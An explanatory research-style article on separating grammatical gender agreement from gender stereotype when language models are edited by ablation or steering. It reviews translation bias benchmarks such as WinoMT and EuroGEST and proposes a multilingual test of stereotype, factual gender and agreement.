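# Separating grammatical gender from gender stereotype when editing language models

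## What are grammatical gender and gender stereotype, and what does an edit to a model change?

In languages with grammatical gender, every noun belongs to a class, usually masculine or feminine and sometimes neuter, and other words in the sentence change form to match. A gender stereotype is a learned association of a profession, trait or activity with men or with women. Language models, which produce text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time, learn both from their training text. A model that writes Spanish, Russian or Hebrew needs gender information to form correct sentences, so an edit that removes the stereotype may also remove some of the grammar. This problem barely arises in English.

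### Three signals behind one ending

In the Spanish phrase *la mesa blanca* ("the white table"), the noun *mesa* is grammatically feminine, so it takes the article *la* rather than *el* and the adjective *blanca* rather than *blanco*. The gender of an inanimate noun is purely a matter of form. For this reason, *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), a set of guidelines for marking gender in translated text, excludes such nouns as evidence of social bias.

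Linguists identify a noun's gender from the words around it. Kibort and Corbett's *Gender* adopts an older definition of genders as classes of nouns "reflected in the behavior of associated words", which is called agreement. Corbett's *Number of Genders* gives three Russian sentences in which a magazine, a book or a letter lay on the table. The verb "lay" is *ležal* for the magazine (masculine), *ležala* for the book (feminine) and *ležalo* for the letter (neuter). The noun's own ending is a less reliable guide. *Djadja*, "uncle", ends in *-a* like most Russian feminine nouns, but it is masculine because it takes masculine agreement.

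*La reina*, "the queen", is also feminine, but here the form indicates that the person is a woman. This is factual gender, a person's gender as given in the text. A pronoun can indicate it too. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) uses the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". On the intended reading, "her" refers to the doctor, so the doctor is a woman, and a translation that makes the doctor a man changes the meaning.

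"The nurse is here" doesn't state the nurse's gender, so a model that treats the nurse as a woman is relying on stereotype. Such associations appear across languages. In *EuroGEST*, Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025) tested 24 multilingual models in English and 29 other European languages. The strongest stereotypes they found were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional.

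All three signals can appear as the same final *-a*, which makes a stereotype harder to recognise in Spanish than in English. If a model's internal representation of the English word "nurse" leans female, that is a sign of bias. But *enfermera* leans female because it means a female nurse, and *enfermero* leans male because it means a male nurse. In *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019) attributed both leanings to agreement and instead looked for bias in asymmetries between the masculine and feminine forms. They found it in word vectors (fixed lists of numbers, one list per word) that place Spanish and English in a common space, where *abogado*, "male lawyer", is closer to "lawyer" than *abogada* is.

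### "The doctor is tired"

Suppose a model has to translate "The doctor is tired", which doesn't indicate the doctor's gender. The table shows in bold every word whose form depends on that gender.

| Language | The doctor is a man | The doctor is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | **El doctor** está **cansado** | **La doctora** está **cansada** |
| Russian | Vrač **ustal** | Vrač **ustala** (or **ustal**) |
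| Hebrew | Ha-**rofe ayef** | Ha-**rof'a ayefa** |

In the Spanish sentence, only *está* ("is") has the same form for a man and a woman. When a model writes from left to right, its first word, *el* or *la*, determines the gender, and the later words must agree with it. The Hebrew article *ha-* has one form, so the noun is the first word to show gender. The adjective agrees with the noun, with no verb "is" between them. Russian has no article, and *vrač* can refer to a man or a woman, so only the verb ending shows the doctor's gender (the Russian literally means "the doctor got tired").

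Choosing a gender is a separate step from making the rest of the sentence agree with it. Stereotype is a legitimate concern only in the choice, when the English doesn't specify a gender. An ideal edit would change how the model chooses in those cases without affecting agreement.

In Russian, *vrač ustal* is also correct when the doctor is a woman. Many Russian nouns for professions are grammatically masculine but accept masculine or feminine agreement when they refer to a woman, at least in the nominative, the case of the subject. However, a sentence with a feminine adjective before the noun and a masculine verb after it is ungrammatical. In *Gender stereotypes in agreement processing with role nouns* (2025), linguists at Russia's Higher School of Economics ran two reading experiments and one rating experiment on sentences that use these nouns for women. Readers preferred masculine agreement,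 though less clearly for professions with a female stereotype. With stereotypically male professions, feminine agreement could slow readers down even more than a grammatical error. A masculine verb in Russian output is therefore weak evidence that a model took the doctor for a man.

For *Filling Gender & Number Gaps in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Moryossef, Aharoni and Goldberg put two English sentences that don't mark the speaker's gender through Google Translate in March 2019. In Hebrew, "I work as a doctor" came out with the masculine verb *oved* and "I work as a nurse" with the feminine *ovedet*. They then translated 1,244 sentences from a monologue by the comedian Sarah Silverman, and most came out with a masculine speaker. Putting "She said to them:" in front of each sentence brought the share of feminine verbs much closer to that of the human translation. It also raised the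 BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 18.67 to 20.97. Some of that gain didn't come from getting the gender right, since even the prefix "He said:", which gives the wrong gender, raised the score to 19.2. The researchers suspect that the word "said" nudged the system towards spoken language.

That version of Google Translate is no longer in use, but the lean towards the masculine has persisted. Rescigno and colleagues annotated Italian translations from two fairly small models, mBART and TowerInstruct-7B, and found systematic overuse of masculine forms.

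### Agreement in Romance, Slavic and Semitic languages

French and Spanish have two genders, which show mostly in articles, adjectives and participles. These words can be separated from the noun they agree with. In *La table près des lits est verte* ("The table near the beds is green"), the adjective *verte* must be feminine to agree with *table*, even though the masculine noun *lits* comes between them. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024) describe the usual test for this agreement in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models*. The researcher gives the model the beginning of a sentence, such as *La table est...*, and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to *verte* than to the incorrect *vert*. Italian adds a difficulty because it often drops the subject pronoun. "I am happy" is *sono contento* or *sono contenta*, and only the adjective reveals the speaker's gender.

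Russian, the main Slavic example here, has three genders but marks agreement for them only in the singular, on adjectives, participles and past-tense verbs. Whether a sentence has to show gender can therefore depend on its tense. "The beautician is talking" is *kosmetolog govorit* whether the beautician is a man or a woman, but in the past tense the verb must be either *govoril* (masculine) or *govorila* (feminine). This also applies in the first person, so a model must choose a gender for the speaker when it writes "I wrote a message" in Russian.

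The Semitic languages Hebrew and Arabic have two genders and mark them on many verb forms. In the Hebrew present tense, the verb agrees with the gender of its subject in every person, so "write" is *kotev* for a man and *kotevet* for a woman. In the past tense, "I wrote" has a single form, *katavti*, but "you wrote" is *katavta* to a man and *katavt* to a woman. A model that addresses its user in Hebrew must therefore choose a gender for the user, often without any evidence of what it is. Arabic raises the same difficulty. *The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus 2.0* (2021), a collection of sentences in masculine and feminine versions, labels each sentence separately for the gender of the speaker and of the person addressed.

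Hebrew spelling can hide a verb's gender. Writers normally leave out the diacritics, the small marks that show vowels, and without them the masculine *katavta* and the feminine *katavt* are spelled the same. A wrong form may then be invisible on the page, and the software that researchers use to check for it can also be misled. *MRL Parsing Without Tears* (2024), which presents a Hebrew parser (a program that labels each word with its grammatical properties), warns that the parser may assign gender to such ambiguous verbs by stereotype.

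### Activations, directions and two kinds of edit

A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers. Each layer then recalculates the list, mixing in information from the surrounding words, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next word. These lists are the model's activations. Each is a vector x, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

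A direction is another vector in the same space, d, along which some property varies. Researchers usually compute it from examples. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (Xiao and Li, 2026) starts from nearly 6,000 inanimate nouns in each of Spanish and French. One of its methods takes the difference between the average vector of the masculine nouns and that of the feminine nouns. Zhou and colleagues used pairs such as *hombre* and *mujer*, "man" and "woman", to compute a semantic gender direction, which mixes factual gender with stereotype.

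If d has length one, the dot product x·d (multiply the matching entries, then add the results) measures how far x lies along d. A feature is a direction or internal unit that responds to one recognisable property. Sometimes a single neuron, one entry in the list, is enough, but more often the property is spread over many entries. Researchers then look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary.

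Ablation removes the part of x that lies along d:

x′ = x − (x·d)d

Because d has length one, d·d equals 1, so the new reading is x′·d = x·d − x·d = 0 for every word. A common variant sets the reading to its average over many texts instead of zero, which keeps the activations closer to what later layers normally receive. Concept erasure, which removes all the information a linear classifier could use to predict a label, builds on the same kind of projection.

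Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

x′ = x + αd

The researcher chooses the number α. If d points towards the feminine, a positive α pushes the output that way and a negative α pushes it towards the masculine. Steering shifts the reading by exactly α, whatever it was before. If "nurse" has a more feminine reading than "doctor", ablation closes the gap, while steering moves both words by the same amount and leaves the gap at that point unchanged. Steering can close it only in a variant that sets the reading to a chosen value. All of these edits change the activations while the model runs, at the layers and words the researcher selects, and leave the stored weights unchanged.

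### When one direction does two jobs

The central worry about all this is that the direction behind the stereotype may also serve agreement. A little algebra shows what would follow. Let g be a direction of length one that carries grammatical gender. After ablation of d, the reading along g is

x′·g = x·g − (x·d)(d·g)

and after steering it is x·g + α(d·g). Everything depends on d·g, which for vectors of length one is the cosine of the angle between them. If it is zero, the grammatical reading comes through untouched.

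Zhou and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.389 between their semantic direction and a grammatical direction computed from about 6,000 common nouns. At that cosine, a vector exactly along g would keep 1 − 0.389², or about 85 percent, of its grammatical reading after ablation. That loss may be tolerable, because a model might need only the sign of the reading to pick the right ending. Steering is riskier, because a large enough α can reverse that sign. The measured cosine comes from older word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector, so it may not hold for activations inside a current model.

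The risk probably varies from noun to noun. Once Zhou and colleagues had subtracted the grammatical component from their semantic direction, most inanimate nouns lay close to zero on it, while words for professions lay well away from zero on either side. Removing that direction would take very little from *mesa* and a good deal more from *doctora*. Zhou and colleagues could also treat the two groups differently, because they were editing a list of words. They removed the semantic component from the inanimate nouns, but moved pairs such as *enfermero* and *enfermera* only until both words were equally far from a midpoint. An edit to activations usually has no such list, and it changes whatever passes through the layer. Xiao and Li object that the older projection methods apply one fixed transformation to every word, so they cannot tell the gender of a particular person from a stereotype.

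Stanovsky and colleagues found that adding a stereotyped adjective often corrected a translation's grammatical gender where a pronoun alone had failed. In one test sentence, the pronoun "she" identified a baker as a woman, but Google Translate used the masculine *el panadero*, even though it translated the pronoun as *ella*, "she". When the researchers changed "the baker" to "the pretty baker", the system produced the feminine *la panadera bonita*. Across the whole test set, describing the women as "pretty" and the men as "handsome" raised the share of correct genders from 53.1 to 63.5 percent in Spanish and from 37.7 to 48.9 percent in Russian. The experiment examined only inputs and outputs, so it cannot show that the stereotype and pronoun cues share a direction inside the system, but it does show that they compete to determine the same endings.

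The most visible harm an edit can cause is wrong agreement, as in *la doctora está cansado*. To complete *cansad-* correctly, the model has to get the subject's gender from its activations. If the edit has removed that information, the model may produce the more frequent ending instead. But later layers may still recover the gender, because some information about the words *la* and *doctora* also remains in other directions.

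Loss of factual gender is harder to spot. If the English text refers to a doctor as "her" and the translation has *el doctor está cansado*, the Spanish is grammatically correct but makes the doctor a man. A reader can find the error only by comparing the translation with the source.

A default to the masculine is even harder to detect, because no single sentence has to contain a mistake. Where the English doesn't indicate gender, the edited model might always write *el doctor*, *el enfermero* and *el panadero*. A study by Sukumaran and colleagues gives reason to expect this. They invented French nouns by averaging the vectors of two existing ones, such as the feminine *bague*, "ring", and the masculine *bracelet*, and let two small models learn each new noun's gender from one to ten example sentences. The models learned quickly, but even after ten examples they were less accurate on feminine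 nouns than on masculine ones. In a similar task, 25 French speakers also leaned towards the masculine.

Whether a masculine default counts as a harm depends partly on one's view of the generic masculine, the convention of using masculine forms for people of unknown gender. Rescigno and colleagues label it masculine wherever it appears rather than treating it as neutral. The default also creates a practical problem for evaluating edits, because a benchmark that only measures how often "nurse" comes out feminine would count it as a success.

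## How can damage to agreement be told apart from a drop in stereotype?

An evaluation needs more than a stereotype score, because a shift towards the masculine can look like a drop in stereotype. It should also check accuracy on factual gender, agreement within phrases about people, such as *la doctora cansada*, and agreement with inanimate nouns such as *mesa*. Any new error with an inanimate noun is damage to grammar. English tests can compare stereotype with factual gender but can hardly test agreement, and none of the benchmarks below covers all four measurements.

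### WinoMT

Stanovsky and colleagues built their translation test, WinoMT, by joining two English test sets. The main person is a man in 1,826 of its 3,888 sentences, a woman in 1,822 and someone of unstated gender in 240. A typical sentence names two people by their jobs and uses a pronoun for one of them. Half of the gendered sentences fit a stereotype (a female nurse, for example) and half go against one (a female doctor). The stereotypes come from US labour statistics, so they may not fit other countries well.

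The translation system translates every sentence, and an alignment program finds the words for the main person, for example *el doctor* for "the doctor". A morphological analyser, a program that labels a word's grammatical properties, then identifies the gender, and the researchers compare it with the gender in the English. They did this for Spanish, French, Italian, Russian, Ukrainian, Hebrew, Arabic and German. For Arabic they only had to look for *ta marbuta*, a letter that marks feminine forms.

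Accuracy is the share of sentences with the right gender. The other two scores use F1, which combines the share of translations with a given gender that are right and the share of people of that gender whom the system got right. ΔG is the F1 score for men minus the F1 score for women. ΔS is the F1 score for sentences that fit the stereotype minus the F1 score for sentences that go against it.

All four commercial systems in the 2019 test had a positive ΔS in every language they covered. Google Translate got about half of the genders right in both Hebrew and Arabic, but its errors differed. In Hebrew, ΔG was only 7.9 and ΔS was 37.8, so the errors mostly followed stereotype. In Arabic, ΔG was 43.7 and ΔS was 16.1, which suggests a strong lean towards the masculine.

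The next table gives the scores that four imaginary systems would get on a balanced test set.

| Imaginary system | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the masculine | 50 | 67 | 0 |
| Always follows the stereotype | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Always follows the pronoun | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the pronoun for the noun, but makes every adjective masculine | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The always-masculine system gets every man right, and half of its masculine translations are correct, so its F1 score for men is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.67. Its F1 score for women is 0. An edit that turned the always-stereotyped system into the always-masculine one would cut ΔS from 100 to 0 without increasing the number of correct translations. That change would show up in ΔG, but the broken adjectives in the last row would not show up in any of the three scores, because WinoMT checks only the words for the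 main person.

A real system came close to the first row. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, trained an English–Spanish system with a ΔS of only 2.0, against 15.0 to 23.2 for the commercial systems. But its accuracy was 49.6 percent, its ΔG was 36.7, and it produced more than six masculine translations for every feminine one. They saw a similar effect in Hebrew after training a system further on its own translations. ΔS fell from 26.4 to 20.9, but accuracy also dropped from 51.3 to 48.7 percent and ΔG rose from 15.1 to 23.0. Saunders and Byrne therefore recommend reporting the ratio of masculine to feminine translations alongside ΔS. *Gender Inflected or Bias Inflicted* (2023) likewise found very low ΔS values in Hindi–English systems that strongly preferred the masculine, though stereotype labels made for English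 may also have fitted Hindi poorly.

The automatic labels are fairly reliable. Native speakers checked samples for every system and language and agreed with the labels 87 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 90 percent of the time. Errors arose where the wording doesn't show gender, as with the French and Italian article *l'*. The stereotype gap also appears outside WinoMT's artificial sentences. *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation* (2021) applied the same scores to naturally occurring sentences, and ΔS for three translation systems ranged from 12.4 to 24.3 across Arabic, Czech, German, Spanish and Hebrew.

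### EuroGEST

WinoMT needs a translation system, but EuroGEST, the benchmark by Rowe and colleagues, tests a language model directly by comparing the probabilities it gives to two versions of a sentence. EuroGEST extends GEST, a set of 3,565 English sentences from *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (2023) that illustrate 16 stereotypes. The English sentences don't indicate gender, but many of their translations have to. For example, "I am emotional" becomes *Som emotívny* (masculine) or *Som emotívna* (feminine) in Slovak.

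To get both versions, Rowe and colleagues put "The man said" or "The woman said" in front of each sentence, translated the result with Google Translate and kept only the translation of the original sentence. If the two translations differed by at most two letters in one word, they counted them as a gendered pair. If the translations were identical, they put the sentence in a neutral set, which they test by adding "he said" or "she said". This produced 14,538 gendered pairs in 20 languages and 56,497 neutral sentences across all 30. Translators who checked a sample agreed with 95.9 percent of the gender labels.

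For each pair, let M and F be the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) of the masculine and feminine versions. The model's preference for the masculine is

r = 1 / (1 + e^(F − M))

so 0.5 means no preference. (The paper prints M and F the other way round, which doesn't fit its own description of r.) Averaging r over the sentences with masculine stereotypes gives q_m, and averaging it over those with feminine stereotypes gives q_f. The stereotype rate is q_m / q_f, and a value above 1 means that the model follows the stereotypes.

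Thirteen of the 16 stereotypes appeared consistently across the 24 models. The exceptions were the stereotypes that women are weak, that men are providers and that men are sexual. Models tended to link sentences about being sexual with women instead. Within each model family, larger models had higher stereotype rates. Training models to follow instructions did not reliably lower the rate, and sometimes raised it.

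A model that always chose the masculine would have a stereotype rate of 1, the same as a model with no stereotyping. Even a partial shift towards the masculine lowers the rate. Suppose q_m is 0.6 and q_f is 0.4, so the rate is 1.5. If steering makes the odds of the masculine four times higher for every sentence, the odds rise from 3:2 to 6:1 in the first group and from 2:3 to 8:3 in the second. The averages become 0.86 and 0.73, and the rate falls to 1.18, but the odds in the first group are still 2.25 times those in the second. GEST guards against this by reporting a global masculine rate as well as a stereotype rate, and any evaluation of an edit should do the same.

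EuroGEST provides little evidence about agreement, because it drops every pair in which gender shows on more than one word. That rule probably explains why the Slavic languages lost the most sentences at this stage. EuroGEST also covers only one Semitic language, Maltese, whose sentences translators consistently rated below those in the other languages.

### A translation model's default gender

Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, measured the masculine default on its own. They rewrote WinoMT with gender-neutral pronouns, so "The developer visited the hairdresser because he needed to cut his hair" became "because they needed to cut their hair". They had three models translate the sentences into Italian and counted how often the profession came out masculine or feminine. They call the result the model's Prior Bias.

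Llama 2, a general language model, chose the masculine in 85.3 percent of cases. TowerBase, the same model after more training on multilingual text, chose it in 85.6 percent. TowerInstruct, which was also trained to follow translation instructions, chose it in 75.2 percent. All three models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the figures are more useful for demonstrating the method than for judging current systems.

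The study combined this with minimal pair accuracy, a measure from *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025). A pair consists of the same sentence with "he" and with "she", and it counts as correct only if the model gets both right. Llama 2 had an ordinary accuracy of 48.9 percent but got only 13.1 percent of pairs right. For TowerInstruct, the figures were 58.6 and 36.7 percent. Many translations were therefore correct only because the pronoun happened to match the gender the model would have used anyway. Compared with TowerBase, TowerInstruct's accuracy rose from 22.6 to 52.0 percent on women but fell from 78.4 to 72.9 percent on men.

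Prior Bias can also miss stereotyping. On a list balanced between stereotypically male and female professions, a model that always followed stereotype would produce about as many feminine as masculine forms and would look neutral. The measure is most useful when researchers report it separately for each group. They should also report how many translations were excluded because the software found no gender, which happened in 9.4 to 12.8 percent of cases on the ordinary WinoMT sentences.

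### Agreement inside the phrase

Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2022), in *Under the Morphosyntactic Lens*, separated translations that get a person's gender wrong from translations that break agreement. They took translations of TED talks into Spanish, French and Italian and marked the groups of words that must share one gender, such as *la primera reina musulmana*, "the first Muslim queen". They then sorted these groups in the output of speech translation systems by whether the words all had the right gender, all had the wrong gender, or mixed the two.

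One Spanish system used the right gender in 74.3 percent of the groups, the wrong one throughout in 24.6 percent and a mixture in 1.2 percent. When the correct form was feminine, it used the right gender in only 33.9 percent of the groups and the wrong one throughout in 64.4 percent. Across all six systems, mixtures made up between 0.6 and 1.5 percent. The automatic check covered only 30 to 50 percent of the groups, but linguists read about 1,200 of the remaining groups and found three mixtures.

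These systems had a serious gender bias and almost perfect agreement. Because agreement errors are so rare before an edit, they are a good warning sign after one, but detecting a small rise takes a large number of sentences.

Some outputs need their own categories. Savoldi and colleagues found that systems often avoided gender, as in *Je me sentais vraiment bien* ("I felt really good"), rather than using a gendered participle. An edited model that did this more often would be neither breaking agreement nor choosing a gender. *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training* (2021) gave its human raters the labels "inconsistent" and "ambiguous" for such cases, alongside "masculine" and "feminine". Agreement is also looser after verbs such as "become". Italian *è diventata un veterinario* ("she became a vet") combines a feminine participle with a masculine noun, which a strict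 checker would wrongly treat as a clear error.

### Nouns that separate grammar from the person

In *la doctora está cansada*, the grammar and the person's gender both call for *cansada*, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. The two can differ with nouns like *víctima* and *persona*, which are feminine whether they refer to a man or a woman. *El género en español* (2016) states that other words agree with the noun, not the person's sex, and gives the example *La víctima, un hombre joven, fue trasladada al hospital más cercano* ("The victim, a young man, was taken to the nearest hospital"). *Algunas reflexiones sobre el género gramatical en español* likewise classes *persona* as a noun with one gender for both sexes. If a model writes *trasladado* here, it has matched the man's gender instead of the noun's.

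Grammatical gender and stereotype can influence each other even in an unedited model. In *Beyond Content*, Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025) gave image generators words whose grammatical gender goes against the stereotype, such as the feminine French *une sentinelle*, "a guard". Masculine words produced men in 73 percent of images, against 22 percent for English prompts. Feminine words had a smaller effect, raising the share of women from 28 to 38 percent. A test with *víctima* should therefore compare the edited model with the original, which may already make mistakes.

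In the Russian *vrač ustala*, only the verb shows that the doctor (*vrač*) is a woman, so a scorer that looks only at the noun would record a man. This may partly explain why WinoMT accuracy in Russian was below 40 percent for all four commercial systems. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) found that the OPUS-MT translation models always rendered "mechanic" as the masculine *mekhanik* in Russian, even when the English clearly referred to a woman. But *mekhanik* can refer to a woman too, so the noun alone doesn't prove an error.

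Russian even allows *novyj vrač ustala*, "the new doctor got tired", with a masculine adjective and a feminine verb. The linguist A. A. Gerasimova has counted how often such mixed agreement occurs and compared the results with mid-twentieth-century data. A checker that flagged every mixture of genders would treat this correct sentence as damage. It should flag the reverse, a feminine adjective with a masculine verb.

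Hebrew numerals test agreement where the endings are misleading. The ending *-a* usually marks the feminine, but from three to ten the numeral with *-a* goes with masculine nouns. "Three books" is *shlosha sfarim*, with a masculine noun, and "three cars" is *shalosh mechoniyot*, with a feminine one. A model that had only learned to match similar endings would get these wrong. Many speakers use the form without *-a* for both genders in casual speech, so the edited model should again be compared with the unedited one.

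In standard Arabic, plural nouns for things take feminine singular agreement, whatever the gender of the singular. *Kitāb*, "book", is masculine, and "the book is new" is *al-kitāb jadīd*. But "the books are new" is *al-kutub jadīda*, with the same feminine ending an adjective takes when it describes a woman. If an edit weakens feminine endings in general, the model should do worse on sentences like this, even though they have nothing to do with women.

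Ordinary inanimate nouns are easier to find. *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* (2023) used the curated multilingual list NorthEuraLex to pick them out in Hebrew, Polish, Portuguese, Spanish and German. The gender of these nouns often differs between languages. For example, *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns* (2020) notes that the word for fork is masculine in Spanish (*el tenedor*) and feminine in German (*die Gabel*). If a test uses the same objects in several languages, its result is therefore unlikely to come from the objects themselves.

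### When the Hebrew parser follows a stereotype

Stanovsky and colleagues point out that the masculine and feminine Hebrew words for "baker" are spelled the same without diacritics. The two forms of "want", *rotze* and *rotza*, are also spelled the same. The written Hebrew for "I want to cook" therefore doesn't show the speaker's gender, but a parser may still label the verb as masculine or feminine.

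The parser in *MRL Parsing Without Tears* uses no dictionary. It turns each written word into a vector that reflects the whole sentence, and a classifier predicts the word's gender from that vector. If its training text more often showed women cooking and men repairing cars, it could label the verb feminine in "I want to cook" and masculine in "I want to fix the car". *MRL Parsing Without Tears* does not measure how often such errors occur.

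If a researcher used this parser to score an edited model that wrote both sentences, the score would show a stereotype even though the text expresses none, and no edit to the model could remove it. Random labelling errors tend to pull ΔS towards zero, but errors that follow stereotype push it up. The parser scores about 95.6 out of 100 for grammatical features overall, but that is little guide to how well it labels the ambiguous words. WinoMT used an older Hebrew analyser, which has to interpret the same spellings.

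It is safest to use words whose spelling shows their gender, such as *oved* and *ovedet* ("work"), and to check for the exact forms instead of relying on a parser. If an ambiguous word is unavoidable, the scorer should record its gender as not visible.

### A four-part test

The sentences below cover all four measurements. For each one, the researcher compares the probability of the complete sentence containing one form to its probability containing the other. This extends the French agreement test that Sukumaran and colleagues describe. Bold marks the correct form, except in the stereotype sentences, which have no bold because both forms are correct.

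| Measurement | Sentence and forms to compare | English |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | Spanish: *El / La recepcionista llegó tarde*; *El / La electricista llegó tarde* | The receptionist (electrician) arrived late |
| Stereotype | Hebrew: *Ba-gan ani oved / ovedet*; *Ba-musach ani oved / ovedet* | I work in the kindergarten (garage) |
| Factual gender | Spanish: *Mi hermana es electricista y está **cansada** / cansado* | My sister is an electrician and is tired |
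| Factual gender | Russian: *Moja sestra – vrač, i včera ona **ustala** / ustal* | My sister is a doctor, and yesterday she got tired |
| Agreement, people | Spanish: *La víctima, un electricista, está **herida** / herido* | The victim, a male electrician, is injured |
| Agreement, people | Russian: *Novaja vrač **ustala** / ustal* | The new doctor, a woman, got tired |
| Agreement, people | Hebrew: *Ha-rof'a ha-chadasha **ayefa** / ayef* | The new doctor, a woman, is tired |
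| Agreement, things | Spanish: *La mesa del electricista es **blanca** / blanco* | The electrician's table is white |
| Agreement, things | Russian: *Kniga vrača **ležala** / ležal na stole* | The doctor's book lay on the table |
| Agreement, things | Hebrew: ***Shalosh** / Shlosha mechoniyot* | Three cars |
| Agreement, things | Arabic: *Al-kutub **jadīda** / jadīd* | The books are new |

A real test would need many variants of each sentence and a baseline run on the unedited model. After a successful edit, the model should give the receptionist and the electrician more similar odds of being a man, without favoring the masculine more on average. Each sentence about a sister needs a matching sentence about a brother, and the model should pass only if it gets both right.

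If the model does worse on the sentences about sisters but still pairs *mesa* with *blanca*, the edit has removed factual gender but left agreement with inanimate nouns intact. If *blanca* turns into *blanco*, the edit has damaged grammatical agreement. The agreement rows contain mostly feminine nouns because a model that defaults to the masculine would get most masculine nouns right without using their gender.

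## Why do grammatical gender and stereotype overlap in what a model learns?

Language models learn what a word means largely from the words around it. In a language with gender agreement, some of those words change form with the noun's gender, so gender becomes part of what the model learns about the noun. Words for women and feminine nouns for things appear with the same feminine articles and adjectives, so training makes their representations more similar.

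### *Viaggio* and *gita*

*How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg, 2019) illustrates this with two Italian nouns, the masculine *viaggio* ("journey") and the feminine *gita* ("trip"). *Viaggio* appears near *lungo* ("long") and *durato* ("lasted"), and *gita* near *lunga* and *durata*. A program that treats every spelling as a separate word starts with no information linking *lungo* and *lunga* as forms of the same adjective, so the two nouns look less alike than they are. In word vectors trained on Italian Wikipedia, the ten nearest neighbours of *gita* were mostly feminine and didn't include *viaggio*. In English, "journey" is one of the ten nearest neighbours of "trip".

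*Donna* ("woman") and *lei* ("she") also appear among feminine forms, so a direction that separates *lui* ("he") from *lei* also separates grammatically masculine nouns from feminine ones. On that direction, the masculine *secolo* ("century") scored 0.073 and the feminine *zuppa* ("soup") scored −0.079. On the equivalent direction in English vectors, "manager" scored 0.06 and "nurse" scored −0.10, so *zuppa* was almost as far toward the female end as "nurse".

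To measure the effect more widely, Gonen and colleagues took 529 pairs of inanimate nouns, along with their Italian and German translations, from SimLex-999, a list of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. They computed the average cosine similarity of same-gender pairs and of different-gender pairs, then did the same for the English versions.

| Word vectors | Pairs with the same gender | Pairs with different genders | Gap |
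|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.442 | 0.385 | 0.057 |
| English versions of the Italian pairs | 0.424 | 0.415 | 0.009 |
| German | 0.491 | 0.415 | 0.076 |
| English versions of the German pairs | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.043 |

English nouns have no grammatical gender, so a gap in the English rows must come from something else, most likely meaning. More than half of the German gap also appears in English, which suggests that the German same-gender pairs were already closer in meaning. Subtracting the English gap leaves 0.048 for Italian and 0.033 for German.

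### A zero score with the gender still there

Gonen and colleagues then tried a method designed to remove stereotype from English word vectors. It computes a gender direction from ten word pairs such as he/she and removes it from the vectors. Every inanimate noun then scored zero on that direction, but the Italian gap shrank only from 0.057 to 0.049. Nouns of the same gender remained close together because other parts of their vectors also encoded gender.

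In a simplified model, each noun's vector is the sum of a topic part t and a gender part, which is g for feminine nouns and −g for masculine ones, and topic and gender are unrelated. The dot product of two nouns is then t·t′ + |g|² if their genders match and t·t′ − |g|² if they differ, so the gap between the two cases is 2|g|². Ablating a unit-length direction d shrinks this gap by 2(g·d)², so it removes a share of the gap equal to the squared cosine of the angle between g and d.

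In Italian, subtracting the English gap left 0.048, and ablation removed 0.008 of that, or about 17 percent. This implies a cosine of about 0.41. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.389 between their semantic and grammatical directions in other vectors. The match may be partly luck, but both figures suggest that the directions overlap without being the same. A score of zero on a he/she direction is therefore poor evidence that the gender information has been removed.

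### Taking agreement out of the training text

If agreement causes the gap, the gap should disappear when the words around a noun no longer show its gender. Gonen and colleagues tested this by retraining their vectors on altered text. They left the nouns unchanged but put the context words into their feminine forms in Italian and their dictionary forms in German. The Italian gap fell to 0.013, which removed 92 percent of the excess over English. The German gap fell to 0.043, the same as in English.

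The method worked well only after many manual fixes. The Italian analyser listed *delle* and *dei*, the feminine and masculine forms of "of the", under different dictionary forms, so the difference between them survived. *Delle* also has two masculine counterparts, *dei* and the rarer *degli*, and a program that always chose *degli* left a recognisable sign that the original word was feminine. In German, the analyser gave the feminine article *eine* a rare masculine reading, so the program left it unchanged when it was supposed to make everything masculine. Without such fixes, the method removed only 35 percent of the excess gap in Italian and 12 percent in German.

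The repaired vectors also matched human similarity ratings slightly better. The feminine nouns *ciotola* ("bowl") and *brocca* ("pitcher") appeared among the nearest neighbours of the masculine *vaso* ("jar"). This result is good evidence about the cause, but the method is not a usable edit, because a model trained to write from such text would have no examples of correct agreement to learn from. Rewriting only sentences about people avoids that problem.

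Kann (2019), in *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings*, found the same cause in Romance, Slavic and Semitic languages. She trained word vectors on Wikipedia in nine languages, once on the original text and once with every word replaced by its dictionary form. She then looked for a single dimension that separated masculine from feminine nouns and tested it on held-out inanimate nouns. The table shows how strongly a noun's position on that dimension correlated with its grammatical gender in six of the languages.

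| Language | Original text | Dictionary forms |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Italian | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Russian | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Slovak | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Polish | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Hebrew | 0.63 | 0.10 |

None of the correlations in the last column differed significantly from zero. Russian has no articles, so the signal there must come from other words, such as adjectives and verbs. The agreement account doesn't explain Polish, where the correlation was low even in the original text.

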